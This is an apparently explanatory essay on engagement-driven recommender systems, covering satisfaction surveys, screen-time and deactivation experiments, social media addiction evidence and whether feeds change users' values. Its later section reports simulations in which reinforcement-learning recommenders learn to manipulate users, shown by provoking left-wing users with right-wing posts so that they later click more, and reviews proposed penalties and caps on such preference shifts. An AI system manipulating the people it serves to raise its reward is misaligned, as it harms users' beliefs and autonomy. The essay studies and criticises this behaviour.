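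Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Facebook asked random viewers of its short videos how well the last one matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3 percent of the matches that Facebook's old rules had inferred from their behaviour. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking raised the number of high ratings by 5.4 percent, cut the number of low ratings by 6.84 percent and increased total engagement by 5.2 percent.

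Other companies also report gains in both satisfaction and engagement. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a two-month test of a method that ranks search results on the Chinese video app Kuaishou by predicted satisfaction. People watched more and rephrased their searches less, and the method's advantage in bringing users back grew throughout the test. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a one-week test on a short-video platform in which satisfaction and watch time both rose.

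These results suggest that some changes can still benefit everyone, like the one that found the nurse more videos of interest. They are weaker evidence of what happens when satisfaction and use conflict, because a company is unlikely to launch, or write a paper about, a change that pleased its users but made them use its product less.

Some conflicts between engagement and what users want disappear when the company measures engagement for longer. Facebook removed several penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or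 two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

Looking further ahead doesn't remove the difficulty, because a company still has to choose what to look for. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions that a platform might ask after a video: whether it was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched the viewer's interests, and how likely the viewer was to return for more like it. Adding answers to the question about returning raised the accuracy of predictions of who would come back the next day from 78 to 83 percent. Adding answers to the other two made almost no difference. In a two-week test, using the question about returning to help rank videos increased visits per user by 0.03 percent and reduced complaints about content by considerably more.

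A company that cares about return visits will prefer to ask users how likely they are to return, because the answers predict those visits. But Mollie could truthfully have said that she was very likely to return to video poker, and that wouldn't have shown that she valued it. "Was this worth your time?" comes closer to measuring what users value on reflection, but the answers gave Meta almost no new information about who would return. The question may be partly at fault, since workshop participants complained that almost everyone gives posts high scores on it.

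### Rankings designed by outsiders

Researchers without a retention target have also tested new rankings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's ranking apparently wasn't even maximising time spent, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension could reach.

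People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of two of the five rankings. One added news and the other added posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues had designed most of the rankings to reduce hostility between the parties, and the rankings did reduce it slightly. A feed can therefore depart from engagement-based ranking without getting closer to what its users want.

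Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial that gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that reduced the prominence of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Yet the engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, so a company counting only those actions would have missed the difference in enjoyment. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

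### People also misdescribe their tastes

Defenders of engagement reasonably reply that people often report the tastes they would like to have rather than the tastes they have. Someone may save a three-hour documentary to watch later and then put on a comedy every night for a month. A feed based on what that person saved would be worthy but dull.

Survey answers reflect more than what people want for themselves. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults who described their ideal news feed were partly thinking about what other people ought to see. Small changes in wording also affect the results. Platforms have found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get noticeably different answers.

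But vanity can't explain everything people say. Milli's participants asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents, though they would presumably have asked for more if they had only wanted to look good. This suggests that many were being candid.

A more direct test is to give people what they say they would ideally want and see how they feel afterwards. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. The models' predictions differed for 2,504 participants. Of those offered the "actual" article, 52 percent chose to read it, compared with 40 percent of those offered the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article. On a seven-point scale, people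 enjoyed the actual articles more (4.02 against 3.52), but those who read the ideal ones felt better off (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also slightly more inclined to use the service again.

So people's ideals held up after they read the articles, although people who want to seem serious may exaggerate how much a serious article benefited them. Participants also read only one article, which they couldn't skip, so the experiment doesn't show that people would keep opening an app that offered personal finance tips instead of paternity scandals.

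People may also find it hard to describe what they want in advance. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had people choose which values their feeds should emphasise, and the resulting ranking did not correlate with the one based on engagement. This does not show which ranking is better. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted and used their answers to shape their feeds. Participants were neutral between the new feed and the standard one only 22 percent of the time, and there were strong preferences for each.

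The evidence for distrusting engagement is strongest where engagement rewards provocation, as with political posts and clickbait. There is much less reason to think that users would design a very different feed of cooking videos for themselves. When people's clicks conflict with what they say they want, what they say after the experience deserves more weight than what they say beforehand, because by then they at least know what they got.

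Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were with whole sessions and comparing the answers with how long each session lasted. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the feed is probably valuable but too hard to stop using. A survey after every video could easily miss this, since a user might give each one five stars and still regret the evening. Cunningham and colleagues found little public information about using people's overall judgments of a feed to decide what it shows them.

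## Whether users disown their own use

Anyone who accuses a product of corrupting people has to show that they don't simply dislike how others spend their time. This is much easier if the users agree with the accusation. When Mollie is away from the casino and says she has become less able to stop, she is judging herself by her own values, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If she endorsed her playing, a critic would have to show that the machines had also spoiled her judgement, which is far harder.

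Many people complain about their own use. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) cites a survey in which 64 percent of smartphone users felt they overused their devices and 60 percent wanted to change their habits. Reinecke and Hofmann, cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), found that more than half of all social media sessions conflicted with other important goals. *Before You Scroll Again* argues that this conflict makes a session problematic, however long it lasts. By that standard, the nurse's two and a half hours of videos would be less problematic on a Saturday.

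Survey complaints are weak evidence, though, because people can make them without committing to any change, as they do when they say they ought to exercise more. Better evidence comes from giving people a way to stop themselves and seeing whether they use it.

### Payments and locks

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. Browsers accounted for 44 of those minutes, so what the paper calls social media use includes some shopping and news reading.

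At the start, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and 0.5 percent said too little. The rest said too much, and would ideally have cut their use by an average of 34 percent. The average participant wanted 22 percent less Facebook, about the same amount of email and maps, and slightly more music and podcasts.

The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. That alone doesn't reveal a problem with self-control, since someone can enjoy the apps and still use them less for money. But over the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants did, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less had made people want them less, which economists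 call habit formation.

Participants predicted this carry-over quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the payments three weeks ahead and could have made the money easier to earn by cutting down early. According to the researchers' model, they cut down early only about 12 percent as much as someone who took full account of their own habits would have.

In the other part of the experiment, 60 percent of participants, again chosen at random, could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could remove a limit for the current day. When time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then extend the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid for doing so.

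About 89 percent of participants set a limit low enough that it would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such a limit in the last three weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

The researchers gave people a list of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and giving them up for a sum of money, which fell from $20 to below zero. The sum at which someone switched from the money to the limits showed how much they valued the limits. A small random group received what they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. People valued the limits at $4.20 on average, and 58 percent would give up at least some money to keep them.

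The 89 percent figure probably overstates how many people disowned their use. Before the experiment, only 23 percent were moderately or very interested in limits, and 34 percent were not interested at all. The survey then led people through choosing a limit for each app and encouraged them to set it. A limit also counted as binding if it would have shortened use of just one app on one day in the first three weeks. The share who would pay something, 58 percent, is a better guide, and it almost matches the share who had said they used their phones too much.

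People also loosened the limits they had set. Strictly kept, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, but the actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Someone who adds time may be giving in to temptation or may have a message to answer. In a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain why a short delay can help to distinguish these cases. A person deciding whether to have more Instagram in two minutes feels less temptation than one who can have it now, so the decision is closer to what they would choose on reflection.

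*SwitchTube* (2026) reports that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, and that users can easily ignore the limits in Apple's Screen Time. But people may abandon a tool that allows no exceptions.

### From 16 percent to 31 percent

The experiment is best known for its estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. The researchers measured about half of that effect and inferred the rest from a model.

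In the model, people know in advance what an hour on the apps is worth to them, but temptation makes it more appealing when the time comes. The researchers assume that the limits removed all of this temptation. On that assumption, temptation added 24.3 minutes of use a day, the amount by which the limits cut use in the first three weeks. Since a payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, a payment of about $1.09 an hour would have offset the temptation.

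Habit then enlarges the effect, because giving in today makes the apps more appealing next week. The lingering effects of the payments imply that if someone uses the apps one minute a day less for good, the weaker habit accounts for 0.49 of that minute. If D is the total reduction in the long run, in minutes a day, then:

D = 24.3 + 0.49D

Solving this gives a D of about 48 minutes, which is 31 percent of 153.

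One result fits the model badly. If habits were weakening, the limits should have had a larger effect each week, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments and locks. The true figure could be higher than 31 percent, because limits that people keep extending can't have removed all the temptation, and most of the paper's alternative calculations give larger effects. Still, the 31 percent figure is extrapolated from the measured 16 percent.

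People vary widely around both averages. According to estimates in the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

People can want to use a product less without wanting to give it up. The brief puts the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and only 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse. People who received the limits became more positive about their phones, which suggests they endorsed their remaining use.

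### Leaving altogether

In an experiment published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. The users were then free to return, but several weeks later they were using Facebook roughly a fifth less than the control group. They may have discovered that they preferred using it less, or their habit may have weakened.

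*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which found smaller benefits. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for the first week only. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. For comparison, they cite an average gain of 0.27 from psychological interventions.

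Participants spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares one app with another and can't show what would happen if people put their phones away. It also included only people willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. *Am I Happier Without You* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider research on breaks from social media as mixed, and most of it comes from the United States and Western Europe.

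Small gains in mood from time away from Facebook can't show whether people endorse their use of it. Someone may feel no happier after a month without it and still be glad to have spent the evenings reading novels. Someone else might feel calmer but miss knowing what their friends were doing.

### Products that people use and wish nobody had

So far, the conflict has been within one person. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied a conflict between what people want for themselves and what they want for everyone. They ran experiments with American college students, who had real money at stake in their answers. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the average values that the students put on four weeks of TikTok:

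- With everyone else still on TikTok, a student would need $55 to give it up.
- With fewer other users on campus, the figure fell to $39.
- When the question was about switching TikTok off for the whole campus, users no longer wanted payment. They would have paid $24 to make it happen.
- Including students who didn't use TikTok raised that last figure to $43.

The first two answers show that a student wants to be on TikTok whether or not most others are. The third shows that the same students would rather nobody on campus had it. No single student can bring that about, and a student who quits alone only ends up worse off. The most common reason students gave for using something they wished would disappear was fear of missing out.

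This trap differs from compulsion. The nurse who watches until half past one is acting against what she would choose on reflection. A student who opens TikTok because the whole class is talking about it may be doing what she would choose on reflection, given what everyone else is doing. Her values are intact, and she objects to the situation she is in.

The difference between the student's two answers must come mainly from what happens to everyone else. Self-control could explain part of the result, since deactivating every account on campus would keep her off the platform too. But deactivating only her own account would do the same, and she wanted $55 to do that.

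A lock on her own phone would do little for this student, because she needs other people to leave at the same time. Some American parents use a similar approach in a pledge called Wait Until 8th, promising not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed. The two problems can make each other worse, because one person's compulsive posting gives friends more reason to check the app.

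Not every student wanted TikTok gone. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* cites a 2024 draft finding that 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed. Some students may have been thinking of their classmates' good as well as their own, and they were valuing a four-week break, which is easier to welcome than a permanent ban.

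Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, writes that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up. Sunstein suggests that many of them may think they are wasting their time on it. A more ordinary explanation is that people often ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it.

### Gamblers who lock themselves out

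Gamblers have a stronger way to restrict themselves, called self-exclusion. A person asks a casino, or every licensed operator in a country, not to let them gamble for a fixed period. This is a very clear rejection of one's own habit. Britain's national scheme for online gambling, GAMSTOP, lets people exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years, and they can't end the exclusion early. More than half a million people have registered since it opened in 2018.

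Gamblers who restrict their own gambling are a small minority. In a 2021 study, Robert Heirene and others examined the records of almost 40,000 customers of six Australian gambling sites. About 16 percent had set a limit on their deposits, fewer than 1 percent had taken a temporary break, and about 0.2 percent had excluded themselves. In an earlier study of a European betting site, about 1 percent of new customers set their own limits within 18 months.

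Low take-up doesn't mean that everyone else approves of how much they gamble. Only about 5 percent of the people who signed up for the phone experiment were already using an app to limit their screen time, but most participants used limits once a survey had guided them through the setup. Gambling sites often make their spending controls hard to find. But some gamblers do want to spend long hours in the machine zone.

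Many people who exclude themselves from gambling later try to get round the ban. In 2000 Robert Ladouceur and others published a survey of 220 people who had excluded themselves from a casino in Quebec. Among those who had excluded themselves before, 30 percent said they had stopped gambling altogether during the earlier ban, but 36 percent had gone back to the casino despite it. In a Swedish survey from 2020, 38 percent of online gamblers who had joined the national exclusion register had gambled while on it.

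If someone signs up for a gambling ban and evades it a few days later, that is strong evidence that gambling has overridden their values. It isn't always conclusive, because some people sign up to satisfy a spouse and others change their minds. Mandatory limits, like those on Norway's replacement machines, are less informative because players didn't choose them.

### Are people who feel addicted really addicted?

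People can misjudge their own use. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram, in research summarised by Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). They found that 18 percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood conclude that most excessive use is habit.

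Anderson and Wood also found that the word "addiction" may do some harm. In an experiment with 824 other users, people who first thought about their use as an addiction felt less in control of it, and blamed themselves and Instagram more, than people who only answered the questions. They suspect that users learn the word from the news. They found 4,383 American articles from a three-year period that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

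This weakens arguments based on what users say about themselves, because some may be repeating what they have read. But a person who mistakes a habit for an addiction can still be right that they want to do less of it. The experiment measured how people felt straight after the prompt, and a feeling of lost control may not make anyone scroll longer.

The survey's respondents were 44 years old on average. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) that researchers should repeat the work with people aged 12 to 30.

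Specialists disagree about whether social media addiction is a disorder. The two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, include gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an article critical of the recent court cases, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi's summary of both sides. Supporters of the diagnosis point to people who lose control, have symptoms like withdrawal and keep using social media despite harm. Opponents reply that the research relies on self-reports, that other researchers haven't replicated the findings, and that many heavy users have no serious impairment unless they already had other problems.

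Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people whose use causes significant impairment and who can't stop, but the wrong word for the vast majority. She adds that reserving the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable, because applying it to everyone shifts attention from the platforms' design to the individual.

Clinicians do see severe cases. Esther Rincón, a psychology researcher at San Pablo CEU University in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain of children and teenagers with serious school and family problems. Patients rarely come in saying that they are addicted to Instagram, and more often the problem emerges alongside anxiety, depression or drug use. Rincón distinguishes a habit from an addiction by how the person reacts when they can't use social media. Looking at it every night in bed is a habit, but it has started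 to become a need if missing a night leaves the person restless and irritable.

In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction that don't depend on self-diagnosis. Participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort to earn time on an app. If TikTok works like a drug, Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts that people will "want" it out of proportion to how much they like it.

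In the first experiment, 95 people were no more willing to work for TikTok than for Netflix. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, but only because people liked it less. The second experiment compared 122 people who called themselves addicted to TikTok with 113 who didn't, and again found no clear difference in wanting. When the researchers made TikTok grey and silent for part of the session, people enjoyed it much less, but their general willingness to work for it didn't change. That looks slightly like compulsion, but the researchers did not find the insensitivity to a reward's value that they would expect in self-described addicts.

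These results count against treating ordinary heavy use as a drug-like addiction, but they are less informative about severe cases. The second experiment is only weak evidence that the two groups wanted TikTok equally, because its data were only about 1.5 times as likely if they did as if they didn't. If self-described TikTok addicts resemble Anderson and Wood's Instagram users, only about one in nine, or 14 of the 122, would be at risk of addiction.

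### How many users each word covers

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four conditions. The estimates below are rough and apply to adults who regularly use social media or smartphones. The groups overlap.

| | Meaning | Share of users | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Wishing, on reflection, to use it less | 55 to 65% | Surveys in which 57% and 64% said they used their phones too much |
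| Habit | Use that a familiar cue sets off with little thought | Most | More than 70% of participants in the limits experiment often or always checked their phones on waking |
| Compulsion | Regularly using it far more than one would choose on reflection | 10 to 30% | Estimates from Allcott and colleagues of how many people overuse it by more than 100 minutes, or more than an hour, a day |
| Clinical addiction | Loss of control that seriously damages a person's life | 2 to 3% | Anderson and Wood's 2% at risk; the 3.1% with severe problems in Meta's survey |

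The range for compulsion is wide because someone has to decide how much unwanted use counts as compulsion. The figure for clinical addiction is uncertain because there is no official diagnosis, so researchers rely on questionnaires adapted from other addictions. That figure is probably higher among the young. The World Health Organization's European office reported that 11 percent of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7 percent in 2018.

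A habit alone is not evidence of corruption, since someone who reads the headlines over breakfast every day may be content to do so. Regret is better evidence, but much of it is about the last half hour of the evening, not the product as a whole. The case that a product overrides its users' values is strongest for the people in the last two rows of the table, who are proportionally more common among gamblers. The *Lancet Public Health* Commission estimates that gambling disorder could affect about 16 percent of adults who use online casino or slot products. That is at least five times the table's figure for clinical addiction, although the two figures come from different questionnaires.

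## Whether recommender systems change what people value

People whose values have changed may have no complaints. An amateur photographer who now cares mainly about likes might say in a survey that the app suits her very well. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect changed values, and researchers need to compare users with similar people who have not used the app.

It also matters what kind of change it is. Suppose a video app starts showing the nurse a lot of clips about crime in her city. A month later, any of these might be different:

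- Her behaviour: she watches more crime clips, perhaps only because the app offers more of them.
- Her tastes: she enjoys such clips more than she used to.
- Her beliefs: she thinks burglary is rising, whether or not it is.
- Her values: she cares more about order and less about mercy than she did.

If the nurse has always wanted safe streets and now thinks hers are dangerous, she may vote differently even though her values haven't changed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into similar layers, ranging from momentary wants to practical goals, personal identity and finally abstract values, and they cite research suggesting that abstract values are fairly persistent. Most studies of recommender systems measure behaviour, tastes or beliefs. Technical papers use "preference shift" to mean a change in what users want caused by what a system shows them, but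 the "preferences" in their models are often just whatever best predicts the next choice.

### How a system can learn to change its users

A feed that scores each post by the responses it will probably get can shift people's tastes, because people get used to what they see, but it gains nothing by giving up clicks now to change someone's tastes for later. A system trained by reinforcement learning can gain from doing so, because it tries various actions and learns to favour those that bring the most reward over a long series of steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a sharp rise of interest in using reinforcement learning for recommendations, with YouTube and Meta among the leaders.

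Suppose an app has thousands of good celebrity clips but only fifty good ones about gardening. Gardeners will soon run out of gardening clips. If the app shows them celebrity clips, it loses some views this week, but the gardeners who acquire the taste will watch for months. If the software is rewarded for total viewing over those months, it will learn to show the celebrity clips. It needs only experience in which early celebrity clips led to more viewing later, not a concept of taste or an instruction to change people's tastes.

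Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their causal diagram has a path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. This path makes tampering possible but doesn't guarantee it. They say a system exploits tampering if it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences.

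Their simulation works like this:

1. A recommender offers a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point for each click.
2. Each user has a hidden probability of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user starts at 40 percent for left-wing posts and 10 percent for the others. There are five users, from strong left to strong right, and the recommender has to infer from the clicks which kind it is dealing with.
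3. A post from the opposing side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.
4. The recommender practises on many users with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing posts, which the users were now more eager to read. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarised in the simulation, and the recommender showed that user roughly what they already liked. It followed the same pattern with simulated users it had not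 been trained on.

Provoking a user can increase total clicks if each provocation has a large enough effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing post makes the strong-left user 10 percent more likely to click on left-wing posts. Seven of them would raise the probability from 40 percent to the limit of 75 percent. A recommender that showed only left-wing posts could expect 12 clicks from 30 posts. One that started with seven right-wing posts could expect about 18 clicks, with fewer than one from those seven and about 17 from the other 23. If each right-wing post made the user only 2 percent more likely to click, provocation would lose more clicks than it gained, and a well-trained recommender would never use it.

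The result therefore depends on how strongly provocation polarises people, which Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed and did not measure. They based the rule partly on a 2018 study in which Christopher Bail and others paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted opposing views. Republicans became more conservative, but Democrats showed no clear change. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their own model greatly simplified. They also found that training repeatedly produced tampering, even though it earned little more reward than a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source.

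*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who, unlike the simulated users above, notice when their opinions have drifted further than they would like and click less. In the simplest version, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the latest opinion and the recommendation. Suppose the weights are 30, 30 and 40 percent, the user starts at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform always recommends content at 1. A user who always clicks drifts to about 0.57, while one who stops clicking returns to 0. Clicking less limits drift in this model partly because the original opinion always influences the new one. That assumption also means the model can't represent someone whose values have changed permanently.

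### Forecasting a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they release it:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's changing preferences from the records. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and the model looks for preferences that would make the recorded choices likely.
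3. Let the new recommender interact with this model in place of real people, and follow the simulated preferences over time.
4. Compare the changes with some that seem fairly harmless, which Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts".

They use two standards of comparison. One is the user's starting preferences. The other is the set of preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picked at random, which they call "natural". The same comparisons can guide the training of a recommender. In place of engagement alone, it maximises the expected value of:

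r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(starting tastes) + ν₂ × r(natural tastes)

Here r measures the quality of the items a user chooses, judged by the tastes in brackets, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the extra judgements count. If an app turned a gardener into a fan of celebrity gossip, the gossip clips would score well by the person's current tastes and badly by the other two sets of tastes.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who tend to adopt tastes that the feed makes convenient. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore more profitable to serve. The table shows the total scores over a session:

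| Chosen items judged by | Looks one step ahead, no penalty | Maximises long-run engagement, no penalty | Maximises the penalised formula in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender achieved the most engagement by giving users a taste for content their earlier selves would have got nothing from. The short-sighted one also changed users' tastes, though less, so a company can't prevent these shifts just by stopping its software from planning ahead. The penalty largely worked, but it reduced engagement by almost 30 percent, to less than the short-sighted recommender achieved, so Carroll and colleagues understate the loss when they call it slight.

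The forecasts were good enough to be useful within the simulation. A recommender that trained only on the learned model, without access to the simulated users, had a combined score of 15.5, compared with 16.1 for one with access. Real people may be much harder to model, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation. They also acknowledge that their "preferences" describe what drives a choice at one moment and are poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences.

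### A cap on influence, and the choice of baseline

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how far a system may move a person away from the path they would otherwise have taken. They call it "bounded influence" and define the gap at time t as:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

In this formula, θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system under test and π₀ for a baseline system. E is an average over the ways events might go, and d is a measure of distance. A system is acceptable only if:

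Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

Suppose a researcher measures someone's interest in politics each week on a scale from 0 to 100. The weekly scores would be 20, 21, 22 and 23 under the baseline, but are 22, 26, 31 and 33 with the new feed. The gaps are 2, 5, 9 and 10, which add up to 26. If the budget B were 20 and the limit δ were 8, the feed would fail both tests.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a sudden jump of seven points would pass. The total counts a lasting change again every week, so a shift of one point would use up 52 points of the budget in a year. Because the formula compares averages, a feed equally likely to push someone to either extreme could have a gap of zero.

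Choosing the baseline is harder than repairing the formula. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone already caught up in addiction or violence, because it treats remaining in that condition as the ideal. For the nurse, the baseline might be a chronological feed, a random one, or evenings without the app, and each would give a different gap. A random feed is hardly a natural baseline, and a chronological one may contain accounts she followed only because the algorithm suggested them.

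A cap also limits how much a person's values change, but whether the change corrupts them depends on how it came about. A friend who taught someone to love opera might exceed any sensible cap, while a feed might foster a small, nasty prejudice without exceeding it. Kanwal and Tran add other conditions, including that the person approve of the outcome afterwards. But they judge that approval by the person's final preferences, which the system may have helped to form.

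### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta worked with independent academics in what Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, calls a "remarkable collaboration". Three of them changed people's feeds for about three months:

| Change | Participants | What people saw or learned | Effect on political attitudes |
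|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news; less knowledge of the news | None detected |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | More from other sources; less uncivil language | None detected |

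Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* concludes from these results that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation. The results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of ordinary ranking strongly shape the politics of people who already use these platforms. The chronological feed tested in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) is the most striking case because it considerably changed what people saw and greatly reduced their time on the platforms.

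There are several reasons not to conclude more than that. Participants had used the normal feed for years before the researchers switched it off, and few Americans were undecided about politics in the autumn of 2020. Chhandak Bagchi and others reported in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce untrustworthy news, so the comparison group's feed wasn't typical. Milli and colleagues, who found that Twitter's algorithm selected angrier posts, point out that such experiments don't measure any effect on what people write. If a ranking system promotes angry posts, people may write more of them, and readers with chronological feeds will see those posts too.

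For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned a week later to watch videos. The researchers assigned the first video at random. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. Three of the four shared the slant of the video just watched for some participants, and two of the four did for others. The fourth experiment compared sequences of videos that grew more extreme with sequences that didn't.

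Liu and colleagues found that slanted YouTube recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but had little or no effect on their opinions. The method could detect some persuasion, since the first video did influence people with moderate views. The slanted recommendations were also more one-sided than YouTube's real ones. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

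An experiment on X had a clear effect on attitudes. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

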